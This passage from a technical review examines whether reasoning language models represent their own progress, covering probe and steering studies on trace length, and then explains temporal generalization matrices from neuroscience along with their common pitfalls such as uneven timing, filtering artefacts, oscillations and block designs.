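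The wave with one cycle ($n=1$) accounts for 61% of the variation in the first coordinate and 92% in the second. One is a sine and the other a cosine, so together they trace an ellipse once. Neither coordinate is periodic. The analysis fits its waves to each trace from start to finish, so even for a coordinate that rises by one at every token, the strongest wave has one cycle per trace, whatever the trace's length.

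A more informative test would compare the same token index in traces of different lengths. At token 100, a clock for relative position should be halfway round in a 200-token trace and a quarter of the way round in a 400-token trace. A clock for absolute position should be in the same place in both.

An apparent progress signal could also come from how the model represents numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) fitted a helix to the hidden states of an older model, GPT-J, at tokens for the numbers 0 to 99, using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the running value in an arithmetic task climbs from 0 to 100, the hidden state would go once around the period-100 circle during the trace. The model would then be representing the current number, which is only correlated with progress.

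The interventions are stronger evidence than the shape of the path. When Rufail and colleagues replaced the natural path with an artificial helix that turned at constant speed, the model's reasoning collapsed. They conclude that the same directions also carry numeric content. Switching off the attention heads most responsible for the one-cycle wave made outputs much longer. Rescaling the helix by a speed factor let them control output length, and accuracy peaked at a factor of 0.85.

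These results suggest that the model uses this part of the hidden state, and that changing it affects when the model stops. They don't yet show that it represents how far along the model is. If the directions also carry numbers, rescaling them may disrupt the model's arithmetic, and that alone may make it take longer to finish. Switching off heads that help with the calculation could have the same effect.

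### Steering along the progress vector

Eisenstadt and colleagues wanted to know whether their progress vector was a cause of the model's behaviour or only a correlate. While the model was writing, they shifted every last-layer state along the vector,

$$h_\alpha=h+\alpha\theta ,$$

which raises the predicted progress by $\alpha\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. If the model uses this direction to judge how far along it is, a positive $\alpha$ should make it finish sooner.

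With steering, the models finished sooner. On GSM8K, with a prompt that asked for concise reasoning, a shift of $\alpha=100$ cut the Llama model's average output from about 500 tokens to under 350. In one example, the Qwen model was asked to count the ways to seat eight people around a table with three of them together. Without steering, it kept generating doubts about its approach and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. With steering, it reached the correct answer, 720, and ended its reasoning after 806 tokens.

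They also measured accuracy under a token limit. Each cell below shows how many of 420 MATH-500 problems the Qwen model got right, followed by how many it answered at all.

| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36 / 38 | 154 / 156 | 278 / 280 |
| Steered, $\alpha=100$ | 100 / 106 | 201 / 213 | 284 / 296 |
| Concise prompt | 53 / 59 | 211 / 214 | 316 / 321 |
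| Concise prompt, steered, $\alpha=100$ | 148 / 160 | 256 / 290 | 300 / 337 |

Steering helps most when the limit is tight, because the unsteered model rarely reaches an answer in 512 tokens. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that the extra correct answers came without a higher error rate, which holds for steering alone at 512 tokens but not for every setting in the table. With the concise prompt and 2,048 tokens, steering raised wrong answers from 5 to 37 and lowered correct ones from 316 to 300. The Llama model's correct answers also fell at 2,048 tokens, from 112 to 102. So steering sometimes cuts off necessary reasoning as well as unnecessary checking.

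### Does steering only favour certain tokens?

The place where Eisenstadt and colleagues applied the shift limits what it can show. They chose a point after all the attention layers so that the change would not enter the stored keys and values that later tokens look up. From there, the model only has to turn the state into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. If $u_v$ is the output vector for token $v$, then (leaving out a final rescaling) its logit becomes

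$$u_v\cdot(h+\alpha\theta)=u_v\cdot h+\alpha\,(u_v\cdot\theta).$$

The shift therefore gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the text. No later attention layer receives the shifted state, so none can use it as an estimate of progress. The shift can affect the rest of the trace only by changing which tokens the model writes.

Adding $\theta$ may well make tokens that end the reasoning more likely, and perhaps make "Wait" less likely. A last-layer state mostly serves to predict the next token, and some tokens, such as the marker that closes the trace, come only at the end. A regressor for $k/m$ could therefore reduce its error by giving weight to the directions that predict those tokens. Anyone with the vector could check its effect on each token by computing $u_v\cdot\theta$, but Eisenstadt and colleagues do not report this calculation.

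The bonus could be small. If the model had the same small chance of stopping at every token, cutting the average length from 500 tokens to 350 would mean multiplying that chance by 1.43, which requires adding $\ln 1.43\approx0.36$ to the closing marker's logit. Real traces don't stop at random, so this is only a rough guide.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a last-layer vector that works mostly in this way. They trained it with reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores, and it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the response. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Their vector had a different purpose, but the result shows that a last-layer shift can appear to change a model's reasoning while mostly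 raising the probability of one word. Changing the closing marker's logit directly is also an established way to shorten reasoning, according to *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey that also covers the progress vector.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, measured what steering does to this marker. They first trained linear probes on the state at the marker that opens the trace, where a probe can use only a forecast. The probes' predictions of trace length had correlations above 0.8 with the actual lengths, for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. (Length forecasts from hidden states also have practical uses, such as scheduling requests on a server. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reports that a method of this kind had 29% less error than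 the best alternative.)

Sheng and colleagues then subtracted the average state for easy problems from the average state for harder ones, and steered the model along the difference. Steering towards "easy" shortened the reasoning and steering towards "hard" lengthened it, while the final answer after the trace stayed about the same length. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, steering towards "easy" also raised the closing marker's logit, and steering towards "hard" lowered it. These changes were far larger than the changes in the logits of random tokens or of the token that ends the whole text.

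This fits the idea that steering only favours the closing marker, but doesn't establish it. A model that used an estimate of its progress would also have to write that marker to end its trace, so the marker's logit would change in either case. The two explanations differ in whether the shift acts on the logit directly or changes something the model then uses to determine what it does next.

Steering in earlier layers can address this, because later layers process the shifted state. Merzouk and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B along their remaining-length direction at layers 8, 16 and 24 of its 32. At layer 8, a shift meant to lengthen responses shortened them, and at layer 16 the same shift made most responses run on to the 1,024-token limit. The direction worked as intended over a useful range of shifts only at layer 24, where the average response on GSM8K went from 227 tokens to between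 155 and 283, depending on the size and sign of the shift. They chose that layer and range of shifts after seeing the results, and they did not test a random direction for comparison.

Sun and colleagues steered along the average difference between states just before the final answer and just before another step. Small shifts changed the number of steps and changed accuracy by about one point. Large shifts made the model repeat the same steps in a loop. Their direction has the same ambiguity as the progress vector, even though they also applied it in middle layers. It points from states about to produce "Step" to states about to produce the answer marker, so it contains the difference between two next-token predictions.

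These studies confirm that hidden states help to predict length and that steering can change it, but none of them repeats the last-layer shift of Eisenstadt and colleagues. Whether a model uses an estimate of its own progress remains open.

### An experiment to tell the readings apart

Editing a trace just before the token of interest would distinguish between the explanations for a probe's success. For example, the edit could come just before token 2,000 of a trace that would normally end at token 4,000, on a task where that length is typical. The table gives the predicted change in a progress probe's output under each explanation.

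| Edit | Absolute position | Forecast of remaining length | Wording | Semantic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 1,000 tokens of filler | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.60 | No change | No change |
| Insert a closing phrase while the problem is unsolved | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Insert a correct hint that saves 1,500 tokens | No change | 0.50 → 0.80 | No change | Rises |

An edit may have unexpected effects. Filler could disrupt the model's reasoning, and a closing phrase could make it stop. The researcher would therefore sample many continuations after each edit, measure how the expected length and the success rate changed, and compare the probe's output with those measurements. An edit that changes the success rate but not the expected length would separate the last column from the forecast more cleanly than the hint does.

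Steering should be compared with a plain bonus to the closing marker's logit, set to shorten traces by the same average amount. If both interventions make traces stop in the same places and contain the same mistakes, the progress vector has no effect beyond that of the bonus. A second test would steer in a middle layer while holding the closing marker's logit at its unsteered value. The model would then reason as usual if steering had only made it more likely to stop. If it used the shifted state as an estimate of its progress, it should still skip its checks and move on to stating an answer, even though it could not end the trace any sooner.

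## The temporal generalization matrix

Researchers can train a probe at one time in a trace and test it at all the others to see whether the model represents a variable in the same way throughout, which neither a pooled probe nor a position-specific probe shows. Neuroscientists have used this method on brain recordings for more than a decade, and King and Dehaene named the resulting table of scores the temporal generalization matrix.

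### The algorithm

In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears many stimuli from two classes, such as faces and houses, while sensors record the brain's response. Each presentation is a trial, and researchers count time from the moment the stimulus appears. They then take these steps:

1. Divide the trials into groups (often five or ten) with the same mix of the two classes.
2. Hold out one group. For each time $t$, train a probe $w_t$ on the other trials, using only the measurements from time $t$.
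3. Apply each $w_t$ to the held-out trials at every time $t'$ and compute the AUROC. This score goes in row $t$, column $t'$.
4. Do the same for each of the other groups, and average the matrices.

The method needs only one probe for each time point. *Decoding (MVPA)*, part of the documentation for MNE-Python, a software package for brain recordings, includes a worked example with 36 time points, which give 36 probes and 1,296 scores. The diagonal, where $t=t'$, contains the scores from ordinary time-by-time decoding. A row shows how well one probe works at each time point, and a column compares all the probes at a single time point.

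The test trials have to be new to the probe even when the test time differs from the training time. King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014), in *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds*, explain that the noise in a MEG recording at one moment resembles the noise a moment later, so a probe could score above chance just by recognising its training trials. (Mehrafarin and Konstas held out whole questions for a similar reason.)

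Sometimes whole stimuli must also be held out. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial, trains probes to separate animals from inanimate objects. If the same picture of a car appears in both the training and test trials, a probe can succeed by learning what that car looks like, so the tutorial recommends holding out every trial that shows it. Brain recordings also provide a check, since no probe should beat chance before the stimulus appears. When the tutorial skipped cross-validation to show the effect, its probes beat chance before the stimulus appeared.

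### What one cell measures

A small example shows how the scores depend on the code. Suppose that at time $t$ the two classes have means at $+1$ and $-1$ along some direction, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. With enough data, training produces a probe along that direction. If the direction that carries the content has turned by an angle $\theta$ at time $t'$, the class means lie at $\pm\cos\theta$ along the old probe. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one then has mean $2\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

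$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi(\sqrt2\,\cos\theta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Angle between the two directions | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 120° | 0.24 |
| 180° | 0.08 |

The signal is equally strong in all six rows, and a new probe trained at $t'$ would score 0.92 every time. A score of 0.50 away from the diagonal therefore means that the information is still present but the old direction no longer carries it. Below 0.50, the probe ranks the classes in the wrong order because they have swapped sides along its direction. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers the score by only 0.03, so a code can drift somewhat while the matrix looks almost uniform.

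A weak signal can also produce a low score. If the class means at $t'$ were at $\pm0.2$, even a perfectly aligned probe would score only 0.61. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study of how the brain represents visual orientation, therefore counts an off-diagonal cell as evidence of a changing code only if its score is significantly lower than those of both matching diagonal cells, $(t,t)$ and $(t',t')$. High scores in those two cells show that training worked at $t$ and that the information is still present at $t'$.

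### Seven simulated patterns

King and Dehaene simulated seven kinds of brain activity to show the matrix each one produces. In the table, a source is a simulated brain region that produces a fixed pattern across the sensors, so a new source means a new direction.

| Pattern | Simulated activity | Matrix | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three sources, active at three separate times | Separate patches on the diagonal | Different codes with gaps between them |
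| Sustained | One source, active throughout | A filled square | A stable code |
| Chain | Many sources, each briefly active in turn | A band along the diagonal | A changing code |
| Reactivated | A source that becomes active again later | Patches away from the diagonal | An earlier code has returned |
| Reversing | A source that changes sign | Patches below 0.5 | The same direction with the classes swapped |
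| Ramping | One source that slowly strengthens | A square with unequal halves | A stable code whose signal grows |
| Jittered | A source that starts at a different time in each trial | A pattern blurred in both directions | Timing that varies between trials |

The sustained, chain and reactivated simulations had the same scores on the diagonal, so decoding each time point separately could not have distinguished them. *Cross temporal generalization*, a tutorial for the brain-recording simulator multisim, isolates the difference between a code that returns and one that does not. In its simulated recordings, faces and objects are distinguishable from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and again from 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. Probes trained on one period work in the other only when both periods use the same direction, even though the two classes are equally distinguishable in either case.

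Many of these patterns also appear in real recordings. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which a probe trained to decode an image's location from the response to its appearance scored below chance when the image disappeared. They also found that the inferotemporal cortex produced a square in one task and a diagonal in another, so the pattern depends on the task as well as on the region. Stability can also vary within a task. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* reports a code that generalized across time overall but had periods of clear change.

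The ramping pattern is harder to interpret than the table suggests. King and Dehaene report that a probe trained on a strong signal and tested on a weak one scores higher than the reverse. But the opposite can also happen. Suppose the class means are at $\pm0.5$ early and $\pm1$ late, and the probe is simply the difference between the two class averages, estimated from 25 trials per class and 20 sensors. Trained early and tested late, it scores about 0.81. Trained late and tested early, it scores about 0.72. Strong training data do help, raising the early score from 0.67 to 0.72 and the late score from 0.81 to 0.88, but strong test data help more. It would therefore be unwise to infer which signal is stronger from the asymmetry alone. (Jitter causes a worse problem, because it can make a changing code look stable, and it is one of several ways to misread these matrices.)

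### Two responses to an unexpected sound

King and colleagues used the method to test a prediction about how the brain responds to surprise. According to one theory, an unexpected sound triggers an error signal that passes through a series of brain areas, which should produce a diagonal. An unexpected sequence of sounds triggers a later response, which researchers link with working memory. If working memory keeps one set of areas active, that response should produce a square.

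Nine people listened to sequences of five sounds while a scanner with 306 sensors recorded their brain activity. In half of the 780 analysed trials, the fifth sound differed from the other four, which was a local novelty. A global novelty was a sequence that was rare in its block of trials. In some blocks, 80% of the sequences ended in a different sound, so five identical sounds were the global novelty. Both types of sequence were common in some blocks and rare in others, which let the researchers study each kind of novelty separately.

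For local novelty, the matrix was mostly diagonal. The best probe, at about 120 milliseconds after the fifth sound began, had an AUROC of 0.70. Information about the novelty lasted for around 400 milliseconds, but each probe worked for only about 100 milliseconds. The brain therefore kept distinguishing the two kinds of trial while the pattern across the sensors changed.

The signal also partly reversed. A probe trained at 114 milliseconds scored 0.71 at that time and 0.34 at 200 milliseconds. If the signal was equally strong at both times, the reasoning above implies a turn of roughly 140 degrees. A complete flip would have given 0.29. If a source had simply changed sign, it would also have passed through zero, and the diagonal would have dropped to 0.5 at that moment, but the diagonal stayed above chance throughout. King and colleagues conclude that the reversal was partial, and that only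 the stretch from 150 to 450 milliseconds clearly matched their simulation of a chain. The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Inhibition may have followed excitation in the same area, or the electrical current there may have changed direction.

For global novelty, the above-chance region of the matrix was nearly square. Scores were above chance from about 150 milliseconds to the end of the recording at 700, with an AUROC of 0.66 at 350 milliseconds, and most probes worked about equally well at all these times. Probes trained before 350 milliseconds did slightly worse than the diagonal, so the code was probably still changing a little at first. The diagonal alone would have made both responses look like information that lasts several hundred milliseconds.

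### Training in one condition and testing in another

When the training and test trials come from different conditions, the matrix shows whether the same stages occur in both, and when. Suppose a task has three stages, at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, and in a second version the last two stages come 50 milliseconds late. Probes trained on the first version will work best in the cells (100, 100), (200, 250) and (300, 350), so the band leaves the diagonal where the delay begins. If the second version runs the stages in reverse order, the best cells are (100, 300), (200, 200) and (300, 100), and the band slopes the other way. If it skips a stage, that stage's probe stays at chance across its whole row. A matrix from one condition could not show the change of order, because a chain gives a diagonal band whatever the order of its stages.

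Dijkstra, Mostert and colleagues (2018), in *Differential temporal dynamics during visual imagery and perception*, applied this method to mental images. They showed 25 people a face and a house, then told them which one to imagine. Probes trained on brain activity from about 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, or from after 300 milliseconds, could also decode what people later imagined, but probes trained at 90 milliseconds could not. Imagery therefore seems to reuse only the later stages of perception, or else the early stages are too brief and variable during imagery for the method to detect.

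Dijkstra and colleagues also trained probes on imagery and tested them on perception, which gave higher scores than the reverse. This surprised them because imagery gives a much weaker signal (about 60% accuracy at its peak, compared with 90% for perception). They suggest that perception includes features that imagery lacks. Another possible reason, based on the calculation for the ramping pattern, is that scores depend heavily on the strength of the test signal.

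The 2018 matrices could not show whether imagery runs through the stages in order, because people may start imagining at different moments. *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference and its reversal during imagery* (Dijkstra, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2020) simulated this variation. When the starting time varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the matrix clearly showed whether the stages ran forwards or backwards. At 0.5 seconds, the band smeared out and the matrix no longer showed the order.

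The researchers therefore stopped averaging across trials. For each imagery trial, they recorded when each of 19 probes, trained between 70 and 130 milliseconds into perception, gave its strongest output. For each millisecond later in perception that a probe was trained, its output peaked 1.17 milliseconds earlier in imagery. This suggests that imagery replays the stages of perception in reverse, at about their original speed. The relationship disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels.

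Researchers can also use the patterns to state predictions in advance. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested two theories whose supporters had agreed beforehand on what each predicted. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain maintain the content of an experience for as long as it lasts, which should give a square whose sides match the stimulus's duration. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts short bursts in the prefrontal cortex when a stimulus appears and when it disappears, which should give the reactivated pattern.

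Some of the data came from electrodes inside patients' skulls. The researchers trained probes to tell faces from objects when the pictures were irrelevant to the patient's task, then tested the probes when the pictures were relevant. At the back of the brain, the probes were over 95% accurate for about as long as the picture was visible. In the prefrontal cortex, they were about 70% accurate for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and the study generally did not find the predicted burst at the end. The matrices fit the first theory better, although that theory's separate prediction about synchronized activity failed.

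### A shift common to both classes

In the example with the turning direction, only the direction that carried the content changed between the two times. In real recordings, the average response changes too. Gwilliams, King and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 21 people listening to two hours of stories (*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, 2022). Features of a speech sound, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, were decodable for about 300 milliseconds, but each probe worked for only about 80 milliseconds, roughly the length of one sound. The brain can therefore process several sounds at once with little overlap between their codes.

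*Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain* (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap at higher levels of language. Features of a word's form were decodable for 752 milliseconds, but a typical probe for them worked for 384 milliseconds.

The 2022 study also trained a linear regressor to predict how long ago a sound had begun. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the true elapsed time. Such a regressor relies on changes in the average response, because content effects that move examples in opposite directions cancel out. The recordings therefore contained an elapsed-time signal shared across sounds, as well as a changing code for what each sound was.

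Hidden states also contain position information, and part of it may be a shift that is the same for both classes. To see what this does to a matrix, go back to the two classes at $\pm1$ and leave the content direction unchanged, but add 3 to every state along the probe's direction at $t'$. The class means are now at 4 and 2. AUROC compares a positive example with a negative one at the same time $t'$, and the shift cancels:

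$$(w\cdot h_i+3)-(w\cdot h_j+3)=w\cdot h_i-w\cdot h_j .$$

Accuracy is different because it depends on the threshold of 0 that the probe learned at time $t$. Nearly all the positive examples are still above that threshold, but so are 98% of the negative ones.

| Change between $t$ and $t'$ | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% |
| Shift of 3, common to both classes | 0.92 | 51% |
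| Content direction turns 90° | 0.50 | 50% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the last two rows, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could mistake a stable code for a changing one. King and Dehaene prefer AUROC because a probe tested at a new time may assign every trial to the same class.

This protection depends on scoring each test time separately. If a researcher instead pools equal numbers of examples from $t$ and $t'$ and computes a single AUROC, a quarter of the comparisons pair a positive example from $t$ (mean 1) with a negative example from $t'$ (mean 2). The probe ranks most of these pairs incorrectly, and its AUROC falls to 0.77, even though the code has not changed. A position signal can therefore lower the pooled score without affecting the matrix.

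Even with AUROC, a probe can score above chance by tracking position alone if the label's frequency changes over time within a cell. This can't happen when every example in a cell comes from exactly the same position, however common the positive label is there. But researchers often group neighbouring positions to get enough data, and position then varies within a cell. Suppose they divide each trace into two halves, and the chance of a positive label rises steadily from 10% at the start of the trace to 90% at the end. Ranking tokens only by how late they come gives an AUROC of 0.66 within each half. A probe that has learned only position, along a direction that stays the same throughout the trace, would then score 0.66 in all four cells. The matrix would show the same uniform square as a stable code, even though the probe had learned nothing about content.

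Using exact token positions would fix this example, but traces at the same token can still differ in remaining length. If checking tends to come shortly before the end, a probe for checking could succeed by detecting remaining length. If the model also represents remaining length along the same direction throughout the trace, the matrix would again show a square pattern.

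## Known errors in reading these matrices

Matrices can be misleading for reasons other than position. Neuroscientists have found that uneven timing, weak signals, filters, oscillations and a fixed order of stimuli can all produce patterns that look like properties of a neural code. Most of these errors can also occur with reasoning traces, because traces differ in timing, neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and solutions tend to follow an order. The exceptions are errors from sensor noise and filtering, since a language model has no sensors and its hidden states don't need to be filtered.

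### Timing that varies between trials

The matrix compares trials at the same clock time, such as 200 milliseconds after a picture appears. If the brain goes through the same sequence of stages on every trial but starts earlier on some trials than on others, different trials will be in different stages at 200 milliseconds. A probe trained at that time learns a blend of the directions for those stages, and the blend changes slowly even if each stage is brief.

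A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that within one trial, the content directions at two moments have a cosine of $\exp(-\Delta^2/2w^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the time between them and $w$ sets how long a direction lasts. If starting times vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average patterns at two clock times have a cosine of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(w^2+2\sigma^2)}\right).$$

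When $w$ is 40 milliseconds and timing does not vary, patterns 150 milliseconds apart are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.001. If timing varies with a $\sigma$ of 100 milliseconds, the cosine rises to 0.59. The band along the diagonal also becomes 3.7 times as wide, and in a recording of a few hundred milliseconds, a reader could mistake it for the square block that a stable code produces.

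Varying timing can also hide a stage completely. If a stage lasts 50 milliseconds and its midpoint varies with the same $\sigma$, at most 20% of trials are in that stage at any clock time. A signal that would give an AUROC of 0.92 if every trial were in the stage then gives only 0.60, even for a probe with exactly the right direction. A probe that has to learn the direction from this diluted data will do worse.

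Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*, proposed a method that allows timing to differ between trials. They first train an ordinary probe at every time point and measure its error at all the others. They then group time points whose probes work on each other's data and refine the handful of probes that result. Finally, they estimate when each probe applies in each trial from how well it fits at that moment and which probe applied just before.

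In MEG recordings of ten people who watched for a striped pattern at a remembered angle, fewer than six probes were enough to account for the differences in timing between trials, whereas standard decoding typically uses more than 100. The stages came in the same order in all subjects and trials, and their timing on a given trial was related to how well the person performed. Fixed-time decoding can therefore make brief activity look persistent, or make a few stages look like a rapid succession of many.

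When the timing of probes can vary, some probes could specialise in one class of stimulus and others in the other class, which would fit the labels without revealing any stages. Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich (2021) point out this problem in *Dissociable Components of Information Encoding in Human Perception*. They prevented it by applying the probes in a fixed order and limiting how far each could move from its usual time. The first steps of the method also use fixed-time probes, which may blur a stage with very uneven timing before the method can realign it.

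Uneven timing is a bigger problem in reasoning traces than in brain recordings, because a model may reach the same step at token 200 in one trace and token 2,000 in another. Aligning traces by token index would mix many stages at each position, so researchers need to align them by events in the reasoning.

### Signals of unequal strength

A growing signal makes the two halves of the matrix differ even if the code stays the same, as in the ramping pattern. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, argue that asymmetries in cross-classification simply reflect differences in signal-to-noise ratio. On that account, it is a mistake to interpret such an asymmetry as a flow of information from one stage to another.

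They recommend a symmetric measure in place of classification scores. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two class means at time $t$, after rescaling for noise. The information at each time is $I_t=d_t\cdot d_t$, with the two copies of $d_t$ estimated from separate data so that noise doesn't inflate the product. Generalization between two times is

$$d_t\cdot d_{t'}=\sqrt{I_t\,I_{t'}}\,\cos\theta ,$$

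where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. It has the same value whichever time comes first. If the directions are identical, it equals $\sqrt{I_t I_{t'}}$, so researchers can compare the measured value with this expected one.

A common alternative is to count a code as changing only when an off-diagonal cell is lower than both matching diagonal cells. This rule can miss real changes when the signals differ in strength. Suppose $I_t$ is 4, $I_{t'}$ is 0.25, and the code has turned by 60 degrees. The expected generalization for an unchanged code is 1, and the measured value is 0.5. But 0.5 is still above the smaller diagonal value of 0.25, so the code does not count as changing under this rule.

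Sandhaeger and Siegel applied their measure to MEG recordings of 19 people watching moving dots at two levels of contrast. The code for contrast changed just after the dots appeared and was largely stable later. The measure does not work for classification accuracy or AUROC, because both have a ceiling. It also underestimates the expected value when signals are very weak, and a value close to the expected one does not prove that two codes are identical.

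The same comparison helps with a problem caused by the sensors. Each MEG sensor picks up activity from many brain areas, so two codes that share no neurons can still look alike. Sandhaeger and Siegel simulated two such codes in areas 50 millimetres apart. With 19 participants and 1,000 trials, about 70% of the simulated experiments found significant generalization between the codes, but far less than identical codes would give.

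Unequal signal strength arises in language models, but this mixing does not, because a researcher can read the hidden states directly. For a probe, everything in the hidden state other than the variable it decodes acts as noise, including the wording, other variables and the position signal, and the amount of this noise can differ between early and late tokens.

### Filters that spread a signal in time

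EEG and MEG signals drift slowly, and researchers often remove the drift with a high-pass filter, which keeps only fast changes. In effect, the filter subtracts a smoothed average of the surrounding signal from each moment. If that average includes later moments, a response can affect the filtered data from before it happened. Acunzo, Mackenzie and van Rossum (2012) showed with their own EEG data that such filters can systematically bias early brain responses (*Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components*).

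To see what this does to a matrix, suppose that two classes differ for 200 milliseconds, with means at $\pm1$ and noise of standard deviation 1, and are identical at all other times. A simple filter subtracts the average over the surrounding second. During the response, this average is a fifth of the signal, so the means shrink to $\pm0.8$. In the 300 milliseconds on either side there was no signal, but the filter subtracts the same fifth there too. The means become 0.2 apart from zero with the classes swapped. With enough training data, the AUROCs are:

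| Trained | Tested before the response | Tested during | Tested after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| During | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| After | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

Without the filter, the middle cell would be 0.92 and all the others 0.50. The filter makes the matrix seem to show a code that exists before the response, reverses during it and returns afterwards, though none of this happened in the brain. Sandhaeger and Siegel suggest that filters may be largely responsible for the below-chance scores that many studies report off the diagonal.

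Researchers can check whether the filter has created a false signal by repeating the analysis without it, or with one that removes only much slower changes. A filter that uses only past data prevents a false signal before the response, but still leaves one after it.

The causal mask prevents a hidden state from containing information about later tokens, but the researcher's processing can add it. One example is subtracting a trace's average hidden state from the hidden state at each token, which is a crude high-pass filter. If the last third of a trace represents the answer, the subtraction puts part of that representation, with its sign reversed, into the first token's hidden state. A probe could then seem to decode the answer before the model had begun to work it out. Smoothing hidden states over neighbouring tokens also leaks later information into earlier states, but without reversing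 its sign.

### Oscillations and travelling waves

Some reversals exist in the brain signal before any filtering. Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich analysed MEG recordings of 15 people who saw 118 images, 30 times each. They kept only frequencies below 10 Hz and split the signal into a slow part and an oscillation, mostly at 6 to 8 Hz. For one participant whose data they show in detail, the score from the oscillation alone peaked on the diagonal and fell below baseline 25 to 75 milliseconds away from it. Half a cycle at 6 to 8 Hz takes 63 to 83 milliseconds, so the trough is roughly where we would expect it from an oscillation.

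The mechanism is easiest to see if the difference between the two classes has a constant part of length $a$ and a part of length $b$ that rotates through the sensors' space $f$ times a second. The overlap between the differences at two times $\Delta$ apart is

$$d(t)\cdot d(t+\Delta)=a^2+b^2\cos(2\pi f\Delta).$$

At 7 cycles per second, the cosine is −1 after 71 milliseconds. If $b$ is larger than $a$, a probe trained at one moment and tested 71 milliseconds later scores below chance. Scores on the diagonal stay high throughout because the strength of the signal, $a^2+b^2$, never changes. King and colleagues found both below-chance scores and a high diagonal in brain responses to unexpected sounds, and a rotating pattern is another possible explanation for that result.

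Vidaurre and colleagues also found that the slow part of the signal accounted for more of the generalization between distant times. Mixing the two parts can produce the reactivated pattern even if no earlier code has returned. The oscillation first lowers the score, but its effect fades before the slow part's does, so the score rises again. Around 150 milliseconds, the sum of the two effects explained at least 96% of the variation in the combined score. Researchers can therefore compute a separate matrix for each part before interpreting a second patch as a returning memory. Separating the parts also matters for interpreting earlier results, such as a memory experiment described by King and Dehaene. Scores in that experiment rose and fell 4 to 8 times a second, which they took as a sign that the code recurred in cycles.

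A reversal can also mean that the brain signals a change. King and Wyart (2021), in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events at Each Instant*, recorded EEG while people watched about 5,000 striped patterns, one every 250 milliseconds. Each pattern was decodable for around a second. Its appearance set off a wave of activity that travelled through the visual areas, and its disappearance set off another with the opposite sign. A probe trained on the appearance would therefore score below chance when the pattern disappeared.

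King and Wyart then simulated about 1.5 billion small networks to find the simplest ones that behaved this way. Their results fit a chain of circuits in which a hidden part maintains the image and a visible part responds only to changes. In such a system, the information may still be present when the score is low after the first wave, because the sensors may not pick up the part that holds it.

Some of the codes in a model's hidden states are circular. For example, GPT-J represents numbers on a helix that includes a circle with a period of 10. Suppose one group of traces is always one count ahead of another. When both counts have risen by 5, the difference between the groups on that circle points in the opposite direction. A probe trained at the lower counts could then rank the groups in the wrong order, even though the model still uses the same code for numbers. Other parts of the helix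 may mask this effect.

### Block designs and the recording clock

A classifier that appears to decode content may be relying almost entirely on time, as a dispute about decoding pictures from EEG shows. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 50 images from each of 40 classes, such as pandas and pizzas, and reported that a neural network could identify the class from half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% by chance. But they showed all 50 images of a class in a row, and then divided each block between the training and test sets.

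*Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the published data and got 93.7% accuracy with the original software. Accuracy was still 92.9% when the network received only a single millisecond of data from a random moment in each trial. Visual processing unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so a classifier that relied on it should have done much worse. But EEG also drifts over minutes, and a drifting signal is nearly the same at every moment of a trial. Such a signal would produce a uniform square in a temporal generalization matrix, extending into the time before the image appeared.

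The published version of the critique, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, describes tests that separate the image class from the block:

| Data | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Train on five people, test on the sixth | Chance |
| Original | Filter out slow changes first | 30–32% |
| New | Show the classes in random order | Chance |
| New, random order | Give every image in a block the same arbitrary label | Nearly perfect without filtering |
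| New, two block runs | Same order of classes in both runs | Far lower than within a run, but above chance |
| New, two block runs | Different order of classes | Chance |

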